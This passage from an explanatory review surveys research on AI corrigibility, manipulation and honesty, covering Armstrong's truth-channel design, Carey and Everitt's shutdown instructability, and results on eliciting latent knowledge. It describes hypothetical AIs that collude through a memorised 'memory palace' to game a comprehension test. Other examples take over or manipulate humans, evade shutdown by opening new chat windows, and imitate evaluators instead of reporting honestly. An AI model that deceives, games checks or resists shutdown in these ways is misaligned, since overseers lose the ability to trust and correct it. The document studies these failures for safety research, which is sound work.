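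True statements can also mislead. Armstrong's February 2017 post *True understanding comes from passing exams* gives the example of an AI that recommends a strategy because it will reduce cancer rates, but doesn't mention that the rates will fall because everyone will be dead. Other true answers may be too technical for anyone to understand.

Armstrong suggested a partial test in the comments on a short post about ways an AI might "hack" a person. If an AI can convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, those conditions don't constrain it enough, and what people come to believe is unlikely to depend on what is true. The test doesn't require a model of a particular listener. But it can only show that the conditions are inadequate, since an AI that fails to convince people of some things may still deceive them about others.

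### The human as a channel between two AIs

One could instead define truth by its effect on behaviour. The third post mentions putting a human in the middle of an autoencoder, a system in which one part encodes information and another part reconstructs it. Two weeks later, Armstrong published a design of this kind, which uses the human as a "truth channel" between two AIs, and the post on exams refined it. It tests whether a person has understood what an AI told them:

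1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about some subject. The designers assemble a huge set of yes-or-no questions that these beliefs make almost exactly 50/50. For every question, the set also contains its negation.
2. The first AI receives further evidence and updates its beliefs. It then talks to the human and tries to convey what it has learned, without knowing which question will come up.
3. The designers draw one question at random. It is in technical language that the human probably cannot follow.
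4. The second AI, which has only the original beliefs, rewrites the question in terms the human can understand. It never sees or hears the human.
5. The human answers yes or no, and both AIs get a reward if the answer is correct.

The random draw stops the first AI from coaching the human on a few memorised answers. Including the negations means that always answering "no" is right only half the time. The second AI acts as an invigilator. It may explain a question but doesn't have the answer, so it cannot give it away. Armstrong isolated the second AI from the human because it would otherwise have an incentive to "dissect the human (figuratively or literally)" for the information inside. To save time, the exam takes place only occasionally, perhaps once in a thousand conversations, and without warning.

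These precautions are sensible, but the reward still depends on the human's answer rather than on what the human believes. A commenter described how the AIs could exploit this. The first AI compresses its advice into a short string and has the human memorise it as a series of objects in an imagined building (a "memory palace"). The second AI then turns the technical question into something like "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color", which the human answers correctly without having understood anything.

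Armstrong agreed that this could work if the human was able and willing to do it. He called it brittle because both AIs must know the exact sequence of objects. He thought designers might prevent it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He left open whether memorised data would outperform something close to real understanding when there are more than a billion possible questions.

A more drastic method is to take over the human. In *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) distinguishes between getting a person to do a specific action, changing their values, and overwhelming their independence so completely that they become a weak subagent of the AI. He thought the truth channel could, with reasonable precautions, withstand the first two but not a complete takeover, because a person who has become part of the AI can pass on its answers perfectly.

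This is why the third post calls behavioural definitions of truth dangerous. They reward an AI for making the human behave in a certain way, whatever the human believes, and so encourage it to manipulate or replace the human. The robot operator pressed a button only as well as a person could, but a robot examinee would answer the questions better, so the AI would gain by making the switch. Armstrong concludes that deception is a "vast and complicated" problem and that researchers should probably treat it separately from corrigibility.

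## Later attempts to separate manipulation from legitimate influence

Armstrong suggested in his third post that manipulation might have a simple definition, but fifteen months later he was less hopeful. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argued that an AI with enough influence over people can't reliably avoid manipulating them unless it works out what they value.

He was responding to Paul Christiano, whose plan for building safe AI relies on a broad kind of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) described an AI that helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed and clarify their own preferences. Such an AI may have only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate. Christiano therefore expected a sufficiently corrigible AI to become more corrigible over time, and called this a broad basin of attraction.

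### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through while he writes his will. He won't have time to see them all, so the valet can change what he writes by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be better. Better still, the valet could ask what the billionaire wants to judge the grandnephews on, and choose pictures fairly with that in mind.

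Armstrong then makes the case harder. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or what to do about the photographs if the coaxing fails. Or perhaps the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is wrong about what he was like then, so the valet has to choose which version of him to obey.

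In another version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, or appeal to the billionaire's emotions or to his loyalty to his own group. Each approach fits the billionaire's present ideas but would leave him with different values. The valet can't avoid influencing those values, because the billionaire has asked for help in forming them.

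An AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse. Armstrong thinks this achieves nothing if the AI can bring a person to the same conclusion through an hour of pleasant conversation. One would have to judge the result instead, by comparing what the person now believes and values with some ideal of what they should believe and value. The AI would need to know human values, or at least a range of acceptable ones, to make that comparison. But an AI that knew them could pursue them directly, so corrigibility would add little.

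Armstrong means this to apply to strong, long-term corrigibility. He still expected weaker versions to help people while they work out what an AI should value, and he listed indifference methods among the useful tools. At best, he wrote, these turn manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". An AI with no stake in the outcome has no reason to steer people towards a particular choice, but the way it presents their options can still influence them.

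### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Christiano proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the AI answers that it wants the user to believe something, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will change its behaviour. The AI could lie, but further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless its lies became increasingly elaborate. Christiano hoped that a series of such tests would distinguish corrigible behaviour from elaborate deception, leaving no ambiguous cases.

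Armstrong thought this was better than any other version of corrigibility he had seen. But he objected that it doesn't help much when the AI has to determine the person's preferences, as in the charity example, and that truthful answers can easily mislead. He noted that the valet, if asked what he was trying to achieve, could say without lying that he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

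Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Armstrong was wrong to judge corrigibility only by outcomes, because the AI's motives matter too. In Shah's view, an AI that steers a billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is incorrigible if it does so because those charities are easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does so because it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal. Ideally, the AI would also describe the ways it could persuade the billionaire and ask which he endorses. Shah acknowledged that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motives or a good test for bad ones, but he thought the problem was tractable.

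Wei Dai, whose earlier comment had prompted Armstrong's post, described a well-meaning AI adviser that still does harm. It openly tells the user that, by its understanding of moral philosophy, they should probably value something they don't value now, and offers to explain the arguments on both sides. The AI is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its effort to be clear also makes it very persuasive. The user can ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong values, and Christiano's test would not detect the problem because the AI never lies.

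Dai then asked which user the AI should answer to. If it answers to the original user, with the values they had at the start, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls a wrongly persuaded user back. If it answers to the current user, the basin may exist, but the AI can move it by changing what the user wants.

Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values in the way they want, so that they do no worse than they would by ordinary reflection. He didn't expect any AI to remove the risk of moral error, and he thought past social changes, such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties, might have altered people's values against their wishes more than AI will. Dai replied that small errors could snowball, and that people often have little idea how they want their values to change, which leaves the choice to the AI. Christiano agreed that these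 problems were real and that corrigibility doesn't solve them, but gave them a lower priority.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define "shutdown instructability" by an agent's behaviour and its consequences rather than by the agent's motives, so that people can test for it without access to the agent's internals. Their main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Only some people value the conversation. The chatbot can keep someone talking by shaping the conversation so that they never ask to stop, or by opening a new chat window when they do.

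Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the agent and any subagents shut down, and U the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A shutdown-instructable agent meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" means that someone sets the request from outside, so the condition also covers requests the human would not actually have made.
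- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, the expected value of U is lower if the agent continues than if it shuts down.
- **Caution:** the expected value of U if the agent shuts down is at least 0.

A chatbot violates obedience if it opens a new window, and vigilance if it talks people out of leaving a conversation that is bad for them. Caution stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot takes over someone's medication schedule, so that switching it off would leave them 10 units worse off than before, and keeping it would leave them 4 worse off. A vigilant person would keep it and still be worse off than before the chatbot took over.

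Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions never leaves the human below the neutral level of 0 on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, and caution guarantees that shutting down is worth at least 0.

Good outcomes alone wouldn't show that the human is in control. The chatbot could manipulate the user, work out what they really want, do the opposite of what they ask, and still shut down in the right cases. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would have an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A chatbot that leaves the user alone and obeys them doesn't have this problem.

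The definition rules out threats, lies and withheld information as ways to avoid a needed shutdown, but it still permits a good deal of other manipulation, as long as the agent does enough good to outweigh it. Carey and Everitt concede that an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 20 worth of harm, letting the agent continue is worth 80, so a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. The agent could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

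Vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. This is very close to Armstrong's conclusion about the valet. They suggest that debates between AI advisers, or tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings, might come close to ensuring vigilance without full knowledge of human values. However, their guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short.

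### Counsel, manipulation and Harms's stopgap

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) reviewed the definitions proposed so far and found none he could use to separate good advice from manipulation. He works on the safety of a possible future AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones, and he declines to comment on language models. He fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own and a desire to respect people's wishes would satisfy both by slowly changing those wishes.

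Byrnes thinks the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the press back to Bob's will, as if his will had no causes of its own. Byrnes thinks even a person's deepest desires have causes, and that an AI that understood those causes well would find it hard to say which of its remarks left the person's will intact. A commenter objected that one can describe deception without free will, as one party giving another false beliefs and the other acting on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes replied that his discussion of free will is only background and that the review of definitions matters more.

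One of the proposals he reviewed was a stopgap from Max Harms's *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). It penalises the AI for any difference between the human's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this discourages harmless conversations, such as one about the history of philosophy, and that he knew no better formula. Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, since even plain facts can change what a person wants.

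Harms replied that he meant only what people value for its own sake, not their plans. The AI may say that a shop is closed, which changes a plan to go there, but it should not tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much the listener cares about pigs. Harms does worry about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Byrnes then added a note that his criticism might be overstated. He still couldn't use the stopgap, because he didn't know how to give his kind of AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

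Harms's distinction resolves the complaint about ordinary facts, but the stopgap would still not work for the billionaire who wants to learn what a good charity is. It would penalize the AI for helping his values develop, which is what he asked for.

### Why a good explainer must care

Another proposal lets the AI inform people freely, as long as it doesn't care what they end up wanting. This extends the approach of Armstrong's third post from a single outcome, such as the position of a button, to everything a person might come to want. Byrnes thinks the proposal fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover true and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer way to put the point, so it must care whether the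 listener understands. What people believe, in turn, affects what they want.

This objection is strong against complete indifference about people's minds, but weaker against Armstrong's narrower rule. An AI can try to make its operator understand a fault in its design without trying to influence whether the operator presses the button. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a similar compromise, in which the AI tries to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments without steering them toward a conclusion. The AI would still have to decide which arguments are worth someone's time. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and may feel the same way as someone whose explanation is right. Dai's honest but biased adviser has the same flaw.

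Byrnes also considered letting the AI learn from people which kinds of influence they find acceptable. A commenter thought this would work well enough if the AI followed instructions and had to disclose anything its user might call manipulative. Someone else replied that the AI could steer the user away from asking the question that would lead to its shutdown. Byrnes worries that the AI could gradually change people's judgement, which would also change the standard for acceptable influence.

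### Wentworth's argument from the parts of one mind

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, gave Byrnes a reason to think that a real concept of non-manipulation exists. A general intelligence probably solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. One part could often do its job better by overwriting another part's goal so that both worked on the same job. A mind whose parts did this all the time couldn't solve complicated problems. Any powerful AI must therefore have found a method to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same method. He called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't describe the method.

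Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. He gave the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. They still care about looking nice while they think about drying the sweater, and that goal takes priority if the two conflict, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. He compared this to studying one corner of a large painting while keeping the rest in mind.

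Wentworth answered that the drying task would more likely distract from the larger goal than delete it, and that this happens when people get absorbed in a subtask and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed that it happens, but said people later notice the failure and learn from it. The only lesson he drew for AI was the familiar one that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop ideas that conflict with them.

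Wentworth's argument applies even to a mind without neatly separate parts, since any mind that works on subgoals has to keep them from taking over. The argument is harder to extend to two minds. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, which determines when a part has gone too far. A person and an AI may have no common goal, and in the charity example the person's own goal is still unsettled.

### Training an AI to report what it knows

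Researchers have also studied deception separately. Friedl, Ward and colleagues ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) whether developers can train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the AI considers it the most probable answer. An AI that infers sunshine from temperature and rainfall readings answers honestly when it reports sunshine, even if the day was cloudy.

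Developers can't reward honesty directly if they can't see what the AI believes, but they can reward correct answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI are exactly the truthful ones. But an AI that answers correctly in training may not answer honestly outside it. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and an AI that reports what the engineer would think both score 1,000. They give different answers only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

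The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the wrong ones. It also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that imitates the evaluator. The second result gives no probability for this, and it assumes that the training method does not favour any one of the AIs that perform equally well. Developers might avoid this outcome by inspecting the AI's internal workings, or if their training method happened to favour honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes honesty easier to define than it may be in practice.

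In his 2018 post, Armstrong hoped that training on examples or formal methods might make an AI's answers accurate. The theorem shows that rewarding good answers can't by itself guarantee honesty. It also gives some support to his advice to treat deception separately from corrigibility, because the problem arises in a model with no shutdown button and no attempt to correct the AI. It doesn't test his reason for that advice, which was that deception can't be defined without a model of the listener. Friedl and colleagues define honesty only by the speaker's beliefs, so an AI that reports a 20 percent flood risk to the homeowner who halves every figure counts as honest, even though the homeowner ends up with a false belief.

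### Truthfulness as one of several ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds truthfulness into corrigibility. Aran Nayebi's agent has five goals, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid large or irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that the lower goals can't outweigh the higher ones. The truthfulness score is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers the sum by 2α₃. The low-impact score runs from −1 to 0 and the task score from −B to B, so a lie can add at most α₄ + 2Bα₅ through them. Nayebi requires the reduction to be larger than this gain. With B = 10 and weights of 40 on truthfulness, 30 on low impact and 1 on the task, a lie lowers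 the sum by 80 and adds at most 50.

Nayebi proves that in a one-step shutdown game the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and says only true things. He also proves that if an agent learns the scores imperfectly, its probability of failure is at most proportional to the error. To show that people also benefit, he assumes the conditions Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution.

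The limit on failure holds only if the learned total score is nearly right in every possible situation. Friedl and colleagues' result suggests that this is a demanding assumption for the truthfulness score, since feedback from a fallible evaluator can look perfect in training and go wrong elsewhere. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with factual-accuracy tests, but acknowledges that these work for chat-length interactions and will need richer data for agents that run for hours.

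Nayebi partly follows Armstrong's advice by giving truthfulness its own score, but he keeps it inside a single design for corrigibility. His definition also misses some forms of deception. It checks each statement, in a formal language with fixed meanings, against the state of the world and what the agent has observed, but ignores what the listener comes to believe. The valet who puts one nephew's best photographs on top and describes them all correctly gets the full score for truthfulness.
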